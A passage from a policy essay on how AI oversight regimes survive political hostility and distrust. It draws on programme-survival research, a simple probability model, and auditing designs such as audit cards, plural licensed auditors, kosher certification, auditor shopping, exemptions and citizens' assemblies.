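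Opinions differ on whether Colorado's regime really ended. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift of attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That reading is generous, since legislators removed the duty that would have made companies look for unequal outcomes. Opponents can also keep using a repealed rule as an example of what they are fighting. Two months after the repeal, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the 2024 law, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

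The federal testing centre still contributes to some public work. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). People who distrust the government may prefer a private publisher, but those who distrust the technology industry will have doubts about Scale because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

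All seven regimes are in the table because they got into trouble, so they can't show how often a contested regime fails. Political scientists have better evidence on this because they have followed government programmes whether or not anyone attacked them.

### How long government programmes last

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress both restructured and ended programmes often, although Americans often say that government programmes never die. Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a programme when its mix of Democrats and Republicans differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

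Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, gave rough figures in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending, including about a 1% chance of ending. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years. At that yearly rate of change, 60% to 66% get through the first decade unaltered, and those that do are much less likely to change or end afterwards.

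*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) examined federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. It found that the risk of termination was highest about five years after an agency began, and lower when the two parties shared control of the government. The federal AI testing centre will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

These studies probably make AI oversight look more likely to survive than it is. Most federal domestic programmes hand out money, so their recipients have a reason to defend them. An AI safety regulator imposes costs on a few companies and benefits everyone else in ways they may never notice. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies of this kind are likely to run into trouble. He also thought that organised interests matter more to a law's long-term fate than polls taken when it passes. About nine in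 ten Americans in both parties want AI companies to disclose safety test results, but if Patashnik is right, that support protects oversight less than it seems to.

Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whose study Patashnik cited, found that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party, regardless of the total number of votes.

### What makes a reform stick

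In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik found that the major American reforms that lasted broke up the network of lobbyists, officials and committees that had run the old policy, and gave new groups a stake in the new one. Airline deregulation did both. Congress closed the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines then built businesses that depended on its absence. Farm reform left the farm lobby and the committees that worked with it in place. Congress voted in 1996 to end subsidies for major crops but reversed the decision within a few years, according to Landy and Levin's *Creating Competitive Markets*.

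By this test, AI oversight has hardly begun. California's law on frontier models has been in force for less than a year. If companies hire compliance staff and insurers start asking for safety reports, repeal will eventually hurt people with their own lobbyists. But this may not happen. Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that new policies do not automatically create supporters, and that some policies never take hold.

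A policy can also turn its supporters into opponents. In a 2015 paper, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this happens, one of which is that organised groups suffer losses they did not foresee when they accepted the policy. Farmers, manufacturers and environmentalists all backed the European Union's support for biofuels at first. Grace Skogstad found that part of this coalition turned against the policy once its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU then scaled it back.

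Politicians can also exploit voters' tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, was vulnerable to this early on because some of its main benefits did not start for three or four years, while losses, such as the cancellation of some existing insurance plans, were easy to see. AI overseers may find the problem even harder to avoid. If a regulator holds back a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the model's customers will complain, but nobody will know whose life the decision saved.

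In Jacobs and Weaver's remaining mechanism, a practical alternative becomes available. Meta could drop its fact-checkers more easily because X was already running Community Notes. Colorado's legislators had a working group's draft ready when the federal government attacked their law.

### When opponents mobilise

Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, defined backlash as opponents mobilising in a way that weakens a policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to take root. Some people react to material losses, and others to a belief that the policy disrespects their values or social standing. In *Countermobilization* (2023), he argued that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses or overreaching.

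A threat leads to a backlash only if opponents also have a motive strong enough to keep them going, the means to organise, and an opportunity, such as a sympathetic court or legislature. Patashnik used New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 to trace backlashes, which were mostly conservative and have become more common since the 1970s. He also studied policies that might have provoked a backlash but did not, including the rescue of failed savings and loan banks and the extension of welfare benefits to people with drug convictions.

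SoRelle (2025) admired the book but thought its definition too broad, because it includes patients who organise against the cost of their health insurance, which looks like ordinary politics. SoRelle suggested reserving the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. In North Carolina, for example, conservatives fought legal protections for transgender people although the protections took nothing from them directly.

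Colorado's discrimination law drew both kinds of opposition. Employers who lobbied against it wanted lower costs, and a cheaper version would have satisfied many of them. It would not have satisfied the Justice Department, which objected to any management of group outcomes. Each side supplied something the other lacked. xAI had the money to sue, the administration had the legal power to join the case, and the charge of "woke" ideology gave people who would never have to comply with the law a reason to care. Communities that distrust AI audits because of their values but have few resources may find similar partners, though those partners will have their own aims.

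### A simple survival model

Suppose that a government hostile to a regime holds office in any given term with probability q, and that a hostile government ends the regime with probability h. The regime then ends in a given term with probability q × h and survives with probability 1 − qh. If each term is independent of the others, its chance of surviving n terms is

(1 − qh)^n

If q = 0.5 and n = 5 (five American presidential terms, or 20 years), the regime survives with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, when h = 0.6. When h = 0.2, the probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

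All these inputs are invented, but the record of federal programmes gives some sense of scale. If 15% of programmes disappear within 20 years, the chance of ending is about 3.2% per term, which implies an h of about 0.06 when q is 0.5. At the same q, a regime with an h of 0.2 is about three times as likely to end in a given term as a typical programme.

Halving q has the same effect as halving h. An overseer should not try to influence elections, so it can only try to lower h. The value of h depends on how strongly the incoming side dislikes the regime and how much trouble it would cause itself by ending it.

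The survival estimates depend heavily on the assumption that terms are independent. If one side won all five terms, and each side were equally likely to do so, the regime with h = 0.6 would survive about 51% of the time, because half the time no hostile government would take office. If the two sides alternated every term, it would survive only about 11% of the time. Hostile terms do less damage when they are consecutive, since a government cannot end a regime that its predecessor has already ended. The low survival rate under alternation is discouraging for American regulators, because the presidency has changed party at each of the last three elections.

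The formula also keeps h constant, but the research suggests that the danger falls as a programme ages. If h is 0.6 for two terms and 0.2 for the next three, the chance of surviving all five rises from 17% to about 36%. An overseer therefore gains a great deal from surviving its early years, even in a much reduced form.

A state's oversight regime may have to survive hostility from both the state and federal governments. New York's and California's AI laws are in roughly this position while the federal government is challenging state rules. Suppose that in each term there is a 20% chance of a hostile governor, who would have a 60% chance of ending the regime, and a 50% chance of a hostile president, who would have a 20% chance of overriding it. The regime would then have about a 79% chance of surviving one term and a 31% chance of surviving five. If only the governor could end it, its chance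 of surviving five terms would be 53%.

The model has only two states for a regime, surviving or ended. The federal testing centre would count as surviving, although it has stopped publishing its findings and has no permanent head. The chance that a regime is still doing its job after 20 years is therefore lower than the formula gives.

### How many parties have to comply

Distrust can harm a regime when hostile politicians win office or when the people bound by a rule refuse to follow it. The danger from refusal depends heavily on how many parties the rule binds. Suppose 5% refuse. If the rule binds 3 million families, officials face 150,000 refusals, more than the courts could handle, so they will probably grant exemptions or not enforce the rule. If it binds 20 companies, they face one refusal, which a few lawyers can deal with.

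New York's and California's AI laws are closer to the second case, so public distrust would affect New York's AI office only if it spread to legislators, judges or the companies' managers. But each of these companies can afford years of litigation.

Colorado's law is harder to police because it covers companies of every size. The attorney general can't inspect them all, so the law relies on voluntary compliance and on complaints from people who receive the required notices. People who distrust the state may not complain, and violations would then go unnoticed. Widespread distrust can damage a regime even when the law requires nothing of the people who distrust it. The same would apply to an AI regulator that relied on company employees to report dangerous practices.

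An oversight regime can survive mass distrust most easily when its rules bind few parties, when the overseer can check those parties without the public's help, and when the people who distrust it do not control the government. Tests of frontier models could meet the first two conditions. A measles vaccine mandate meets neither, because herd immunity fails once more than a few per cent of families refuse. Rules on how individuals use AI models downloaded to their own computers would be closer to the vaccine mandate.

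### Can a regime last without legitimacy?

Industry support, court protection and obscurity have each kept regimes going, so a sceptic might argue that trust hardly matters. But relying on them has usually had drawbacks.

The Affordable Care Act is a good example of a contested law that survived with industry support. Republicans fought it for a decade in Congress, the states and the courts, and for much of that time more Americans disliked it than liked it. In 2017 the Senate came within one vote of passing a repeal bill. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the law was saved partly by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which it had expanded. Millions of patients depended on Medicaid, as did hospitals, insurers and many governors. The penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to restrain costs had no such defenders,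 and Congress removed them, although the economists who helped design the law had thought some of these measures the most important for controlling spending.

The law survived, but organised interests strongly influenced which parts of it did. AI companies would probably defend a rule that spared them 50 different state rules. They have less reason to defend rules that make them report embarrassing incidents, which may protect the public most.

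Courts can protect a regime from a hostile government, as a federal judge did by suspending the new childhood vaccine schedule, but they need a law to apply. The federal AI testing centre has no law of its own. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passes such a bill, a later administration could not abolish the centre without Congress. That administration could still weaken the centre by leaving the director's post empty, as the SEC weakened its climate rule by leaving it in place but declining to defend it in court.

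A policy can go largely unnoticed for decades. The recommendation to vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B attracted little public attention for most of the 34 years after 1991. Then a committee under new control voted against it at a single meeting. AI overseers are unlikely to go that long without public attention, because most Americans already think the technology is developing too fast. An overseer that keeps out of sight also cannot build the record of fair work that might win over people who doubt it.

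A regime can last without broad public trust, and such trust isn't enough to protect it, since the federal testing centre had supporters in both parties and still lost much of its independence. A regime needs the acceptance of the people who could stop it at short notice, mainly the officials who run it, the judges who hear challenges to it and the companies that obey it. For AI overseers, the companies' acceptance is probably the least tested, because California's and New York's laws mostly require developers to submit plans and reports, which cost them little. Companies may be much less willing to support an overseer that stops them from releasing a profitable model, and the overseer would then need defenders outside the industry.

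## Ways to make oversight acceptable to opposed communities

People outside the industry will defend an overseer only if people with opposed values can accept its work. Designers of AI rules have at least seven ways to encourage such acceptance. To compare them, suppose that a company releases a general-purpose model and an auditor tests whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A recruitment firm uses the same model to rank job applicants, and a second auditor finds that the model recommends interviews for 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women. The conservative association does not object to the first audit but rejects the second, while the civil rights organisation wants both.

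### A narrow remit

The simplest design limits the overseer to harms that nearly everyone rejects. Illinois took this approach in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act draws heavily on California's and New York's laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes. Republican legislators in one state can therefore accept a narrow law that their national leaders dislike. But this was an easy vote, because the audits will cost Illinois voters nothing and apply only to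 a few very large companies.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three state laws cover only the most severe harms. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage defines catastrophic risk much as California and New York do, covering only single, large-scale incidents. The biological-weapons test easily fits this definition, but the hiring audit does not, and neither would an audit of a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time.

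Women whom the model ranked too low would have to rely on older discrimination laws, as in Colorado since the repeal. The civil rights organisation could fairly complain that the narrow remit had settled the argument in its opponents' favour. A legislature could instead give the two audits to separate bodies so that a fight over hiring would not endanger the safety tests, but the applicants would still depend on a body that one side wants to abolish.

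### Published reasons and appeals

People who suspect an auditor of bias need to trust it less if they can check its work. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card". The card states who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the results. Auditors should justify their methods, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They should also say what would make the findings outdated, such as further training of the model.

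Outsiders need to know what access an auditor had because it determines how much weight a pass deserves. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) contrast auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers (black-box access) with auditors who can also examine and retrain it (white-box access). Retraining can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss. If our first auditor had only black-box access, the biological-weapons result would mean much less. Yet the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged only 0.35 out of 2 on access, and eight stated no assumptions.

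A card for the biological-weapons test would record how much worse the auditor considered a missed danger than a false alarm. A card for the hiring audit would record that the auditor applied the four-fifths rule, and why. The conservative association could then see that the figures were right and object to the rule itself, which would be progress even though the two sides would still disagree.

Safety auditors also have the most to withhold, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might guide an attacker. The Illinois bill's pre-passage text requires the audit report to include the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and anything that threatens security, as long as it explains in general terms what it removed. The copy it sends to the attorney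 general has the same redactions. Doubtful readers, and to some extent the state, would have to trust the company's judgement about what to leave out.

Appeals give people a way to act on what they read. Usually only the parties to a decision can appeal, here the recruitment firm or a rejected applicant, so the conservative association could not. It would need a chance to challenge the standard before it took effect. American agencies already invite public comments on most proposed rules, but companies have more time to write them. *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites research showing that industry supplied 60% to 65% of the responses to draft American accounting standards. A regulator could pay for smaller groups to take part. Research on fair procedure, including Tom Tyler's, suggests that a hearing would help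 most with people who have no strong moral conviction about the outcome.

### Mixed panels and agreement across camps

A panel drawn from opposed camps may reassure people who think the experts all come from one side. It works better if a decision needs support from members of each camp, as X's Community Notes requires before it publishes a note. Otherwise the majority can outvote the rest.

A panel with equal numbers from the conservative association and the civil rights organisation would probably approve the biological-weapons test quickly. It would split over the four-fifths rule but might agree on the résumé test, which changes only the applicant's name. If it did, it would still miss faults that this test cannot detect, such as a penalty for gaps in employment that mostly affects mothers.

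The default rule for when the panel cannot agree then becomes very important. If disagreement means no audit, opponents can block the audit by refusing every proposal. If the old audit continues until both camps vote to change it, its supporters can keep it by refusing every change. Whoever writes the default rule therefore makes much of the decision that the two camps were meant to make together.

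The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, shows the risk of balancing a regulator by party. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and major decisions need four votes. Neither party can easily use it against the other, but commissioners have often deadlocked, and departures in 2025 left too few of them to act. Party balance also depends on presidents respecting it. In March 2025 President Trump removed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Balance probably does little for trust in the short term, since in the experiment with Facebook users an expert panel barely softened the reaction to an unwelcome decision.

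### Plural auditing

Communities that distrust one auditor might accept another, and plural auditing gives them, or the companies, a choice. The best-known version is in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but may switch to another. The regulator writes detailed rules, tests the company's systems and can impose fines. The government checks the private regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

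Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every developer of frontier models had to hire a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would decide which firms to license, starting from the general principle that a test should give "high confidence" that attackers could not get meaningful help from the model. The experts would make the requirements more exact as they learned. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw money and talent into testing methods, which governments are bad at inventing.

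The proposal deals with distrust of auditors much better than with distrust of rules. Companies would choose among licensed private regulators by cost and efficiency, while the government would set the goals for everyone. A country could set its own goals for how a facial recognition system treats different groups, and license only the regulators whose methods it trusted. But within one country, the conservative association would still face whatever hiring rule the government had chosen. Hadfield and Clark accept this because they think discrimination is a matter for legislators, judges and juries rather than engineers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their paper and also relies on competing private bodies.

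Legislators have begun to adopt parts of the idea. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026, one setting criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover, which are checks of a company's controls and systems needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

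Other governments have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, and Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for such organisations and sponsored California's verification bill. These votes show that both parties like the idea, though a study or a pilot commits them to very little.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in Congress that would have the federal AI testing centre license verification organisations to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an organisation that found a serious breach would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states. But the testing centre has since moved closer to the White House. If one side controlled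 the body that licensed every auditor, having several auditors would offer much less protection than it seems to.

### What kosher certification shows

Religious communities have lived with plural auditing for decades. A shopper cannot tell from a piece of meat whether the butcher followed Jewish dietary (kosher) law. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes a kosher trade once full of fraud. New York City officials estimated in 1925 that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. By the late 1930s, the city and state had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

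Private certifiers did better, helped by the growth of packaged food, which was cheaper to supervise than meat. The largest, the Orthodox Union, certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 by 1970. It paid its inspectors fixed salaries whether or not a product passed, instead of letting a food company pay a local rabbi directly. The United States now has more than 300 kosher certifiers. Most of the leading ones follow common standards, but some are stricter or more lenient, so members of the same faith can disagree about the rules and still buy food they trust.

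By its own figures, the Orthodox Union certifies roughly half a million products as kosher each year, and its lawyers take action over about 50 of them. New York State inspectors also found only four violations in more than 3,700 inspections of food plants between 2005 and 2010. Lytton admits that nobody can measure the quality of the standards objectively, because rabbis disagree about what Jewish law requires.

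Lytton credits this record partly to a shared religious mission and partly to five features of the market. Demand from shoppers is strong enough that companies pay for certification. Certifiers compete on reliability. They also depend on one another, since vanilla extract certified by one may go into ice cream certified by another. A few large agencies can agree on standards. Finally, a small core of observant shoppers, about 8% of those who buy kosher food, watch for mistakes and tell others about them.

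Kosher certification still has scandals. In 2013 a Los Angeles butcher lost its certification after an investigator filmed its owner bringing in unsupervised meat. The certifier responsible lost business to a rival and called in the Orthodox Union to examine its work, according to The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food*.

Observant Jews who eat the wrong food bear the religious harm themselves, so they have good reason to be vigilant about kosher certification. Our two audits have a different kind of market. Most of the people an engineered epidemic might kill are not the developer's customers, and in the hiring case, the employer pays for the audit while rejected applicants suffer from its mistakes. Kosher certification is a better model for products that a community buys for its own use, such as a tutoring program for a religious school.

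Lytton's other example, Underwriters Laboratories, is closer. It began testing electrical goods for fire risk in the 1890s with money from insurers, who had to pay when a building burned down. Insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims might similarly demand honest hiring audits. Insuring against an epidemic is much harder, because the losses could exceed what any insurer could pay.

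### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Competition can also reward lenient auditors. Lytton cites the credit rating agencies that approved worthless mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites a private auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

Letting developers shop for auditors quickly weakens a test. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe one, and that auditors make their mistakes independently. A developer that can try three auditors and use any pass would get a dangerous model through about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single auditor. If all three auditors must pass the model, a dangerous one gets through less than 1% of the time, but the share of safe models that fail rises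 from 5% to about 14%.

| Number of auditors | Dangerous model passes if one approval is enough | Dangerous model passes if all must approve | Safe model fails if all must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 1% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | less than 0.1% | 23% |

Real auditors often use similar tests and so make similar mistakes, which would make both effects smaller. But a developer can also ask around and hire whichever auditor seems most lenient, without failing a test first.

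The Illinois bill guards against some of this. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But each developer chooses its own auditor every year, and an auditor with three large clients would lose perhaps a third of its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could not support real competition among regulators. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Their upper limits are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

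The best evidence for a remedy comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 polluting factories there. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

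Assigning auditors removes the choice that was supposed to win over doubtful communities. A state could keep some choice by assigning the first auditor and letting a distrustful community nominate a second from a licensed list. The second auditor could add a warning but not cancel one. Sceptics could then check the biological-weapons test without weakening it. In the hiring case, the conservative association's auditor would apply a different rule from the first auditor's, and readers would get two honest reports with opposite verdicts. A legislature or a court would still have to choose between them.

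### Exemptions

Conscience clauses kept England's smallpox vaccination law in force for decades, but whether an exemption is safe depends mainly on who would suffer if the objectors were wrong. A church that picks a chatbot to teach its own doctrine mostly affects its own members. The biological-weapons test protects everyone, so it should have no exemption for religious or political objections. A youth ministry that builds a chatbot on a large company's model would not need an exemption from that test if the company has tested the model and the ministry has not removed its safeguards.

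Illinois already makes a large exemption from its audit requirement for a different reason. It requires audits only of developers with very large revenues, which spares small firms the expense. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous, and outside audits would miss it.

Hiring is harder, because an employer's choices affect applicants who may not share its beliefs. In *Amos* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed the Mormon Church to dismiss a building engineer at its gymnasium because he was not a member in good standing. Under that ruling, a diocese could tell the hiring software to prefer Catholic accountants, but the ruling would not allow it to prefer men. An auditor could respect the exemption by comparing Catholic men with Catholic women, and still report any gap between them.

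Exemptions also tend to spread. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court extended a religious exemption from federal rules on contraceptive insurance to family-owned businesses. If any employer could avoid a hiring audit by claiming a religious objection, some would claim one to save money. Publishing how many employers use the exemption would at least let legislators see when it had begun to undermine the audit requirement.

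### Trusted messengers

An overseer can keep its rules and change who explains them. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, recruited 1,765 American Christians who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. Everyone saw a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched a video of him answering questions about the vaccines, and read a short essay on doctors' support for vaccination. For a random half, the biography identified Collins as a Christian, the video opened with a statement of his faith, and the essay added that many medical experts are religious.

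On 100-point scales, the religious version raised viewers' belief that Collins shared their values by 14.2 points and their trust in him by 8.4. It raised their intention to get vaccinated by only 1.5 points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 2.7. The effects were larger among more religious people, whom health officials most needed to reach. The participants were still unvaccinated in May and June 2021, when most adults could already get a vaccine, and they reported only their intentions.

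Party leaders had a somewhat larger effect in another experiment that year. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement from leading Republicans (including a video of Trump), one from Democrats (including President Biden), or neither. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than with none, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic one. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. An overseer who chooses the wrong messenger can therefore end up with less support than if it had sent no one.

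An overseer could easily find a conservative Christian biologist who sincerely supports the biological-weapons test. It could find far fewer conservatives who sincerely support the four-fifths rule, and if it hired someone to pretend, the association would eventually find out. Messengers are most useful when the community already shares the aim and distrusts only the people pursuing it. They can also be dangerous, because a popular pastor could persuade a congregation to trust a careless auditor as effectively as a good one.

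### Citizens' assemblies and public input

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot to reflect the population hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. People who distrust officials might accept a decision by people like themselves. An assembly could also settle choices that auditors should not make alone. For the biological-weapons test, it could decide how many extra false alarms to accept in order to miss one fewer danger. For the hiring audit, it could choose between equal standards and equal results after hearing both the association and the civil rights organisation.

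Ireland used a citizens' assembly for a question that divided religious and secular people at least as deeply. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. A year later, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The similar results suggest that the assembly represented the public well. But the referendum gave the decision its authority, and the assembly's discussions did not change the minds of people who regard abortion as killing.

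Governments also have to take the results seriously. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention, a group of 150 citizens, "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and members gave its response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a lighter version. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour, kept the statements that won support across opinion groups, and trained a small model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The model did as well on language and maths tests as one trained on the company's rules, and showed less social bias. The method produces rules that opposed groups can accept, but it leaves out the questions they disagree on, and these could easily include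 how to compare men's and women's interview rates.

People who distrust the government are the most likely to refuse its invitation, so a sample that matches the population by age, sex and region may still miss them. Organisers could reduce this problem by also matching on trust in government. A small religious minority would get one or two seats at most, and would need other protection.

### Does distrust by itself deserve accommodation?

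All seven designs cost something, so an overseer has to decide whose distrust justifies the expense. One view is that any widespread distrust is enough. People have to live under the rules whether or not their suspicions are correct, and a regime that ignores their distrust may lose compliance, funding or the next election. Officials are also poor judges of whether distrust of officials is warranted. Facebook's reversal on the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 is one example. If only reasonable suspicions had counted, the same experts would have decided which ones were reasonable.

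The opposing view is that only warranted distrust deserves a response. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that the aim should be well-placed trust, not more trust. Trusting a dishonest auditor is a mistake, and so is distrusting an honest one. If distrust alone won concessions, groups would have a reason to create it. A tobacco executive's 1969 memo described doubt as the industry's product. Concessions can also hurt people outside the bargain. If a regulator drops a hiring audit to placate an association that opposes it, women applying for jobs lose the audit's protection.

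A Florida court took a white child away from her mother, who had married a black man, because other people's prejudice might harm the child. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. The prejudice was real and could have hurt the child, but the justices held that the law could not give effect to it. An overseer who weakened an audit because some citizens resented the people it protected would be making the same mistake as the Florida court.

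The two views are easier to reconcile if accommodations are sorted by how much they burden other people. Distrust alone is reason enough to explain a decision, hold a hearing or allow a second auditor, because these steps burden others little and may show whether the suspicion was right. Removing a protection needs a reason that would still be convincing if everyone trusted the overseer. People who merely distrust the biological-weapons tester should therefore get another tester rather than a waiver. The association's objection to the four-fifths rule does not depend on distrust, because even an honest auditor would be applying a disputed rule. It deserves an answer on its merits, although the association may still lose the vote.

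### Recognising bad-faith objections

Some objectors do not care about the values they cite. A recruitment firm might attack the hiring audit as ideological when its real concern is the bill. Motives are hard to see, but an overseer can offer a change that meets the stated complaint and watch how objectors respond. The association says it objects to comparing totals by sex, so the auditor can offer the test with swapped names instead. If the recruitment firm makes the same objection but also rejects this test, and cannot describe any audit it would accept, it probably objects to being audited at all.

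Consistency is another clue to whether a group is defending a principle. Its claim is weaker if it calls unequal results proof of bias when its own members suffer but irrelevant when others do, or if it objects to officials imposing values but imposes its own after winning office. Funding is also relevant, so an overseer can reasonably ask organisations that give evidence to disclose who pays them.

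None of these signs is conclusive. Sincere people are often inconsistent, and a congregation without a lawyer may be unable to draft an alternative audit. A company can have both a selfish motive and a sound argument, as xAI may have had when it challenged Colorado's exemption for diversity programmes.

An overseer is safer answering a community's objection as if it were sincere, and considering any doubts about motive only when deciding how much delay to allow. Colorado's civil rights commission ruled against a Christian baker who had refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. During the case, one commissioner called the use of religion to justify discrimination despicable rhetoric. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), the Supreme Court overturned the ruling by seven votes to two because the commission had shown hostility to the baker's faith. The justices did not decide whether he had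 a right to refuse.
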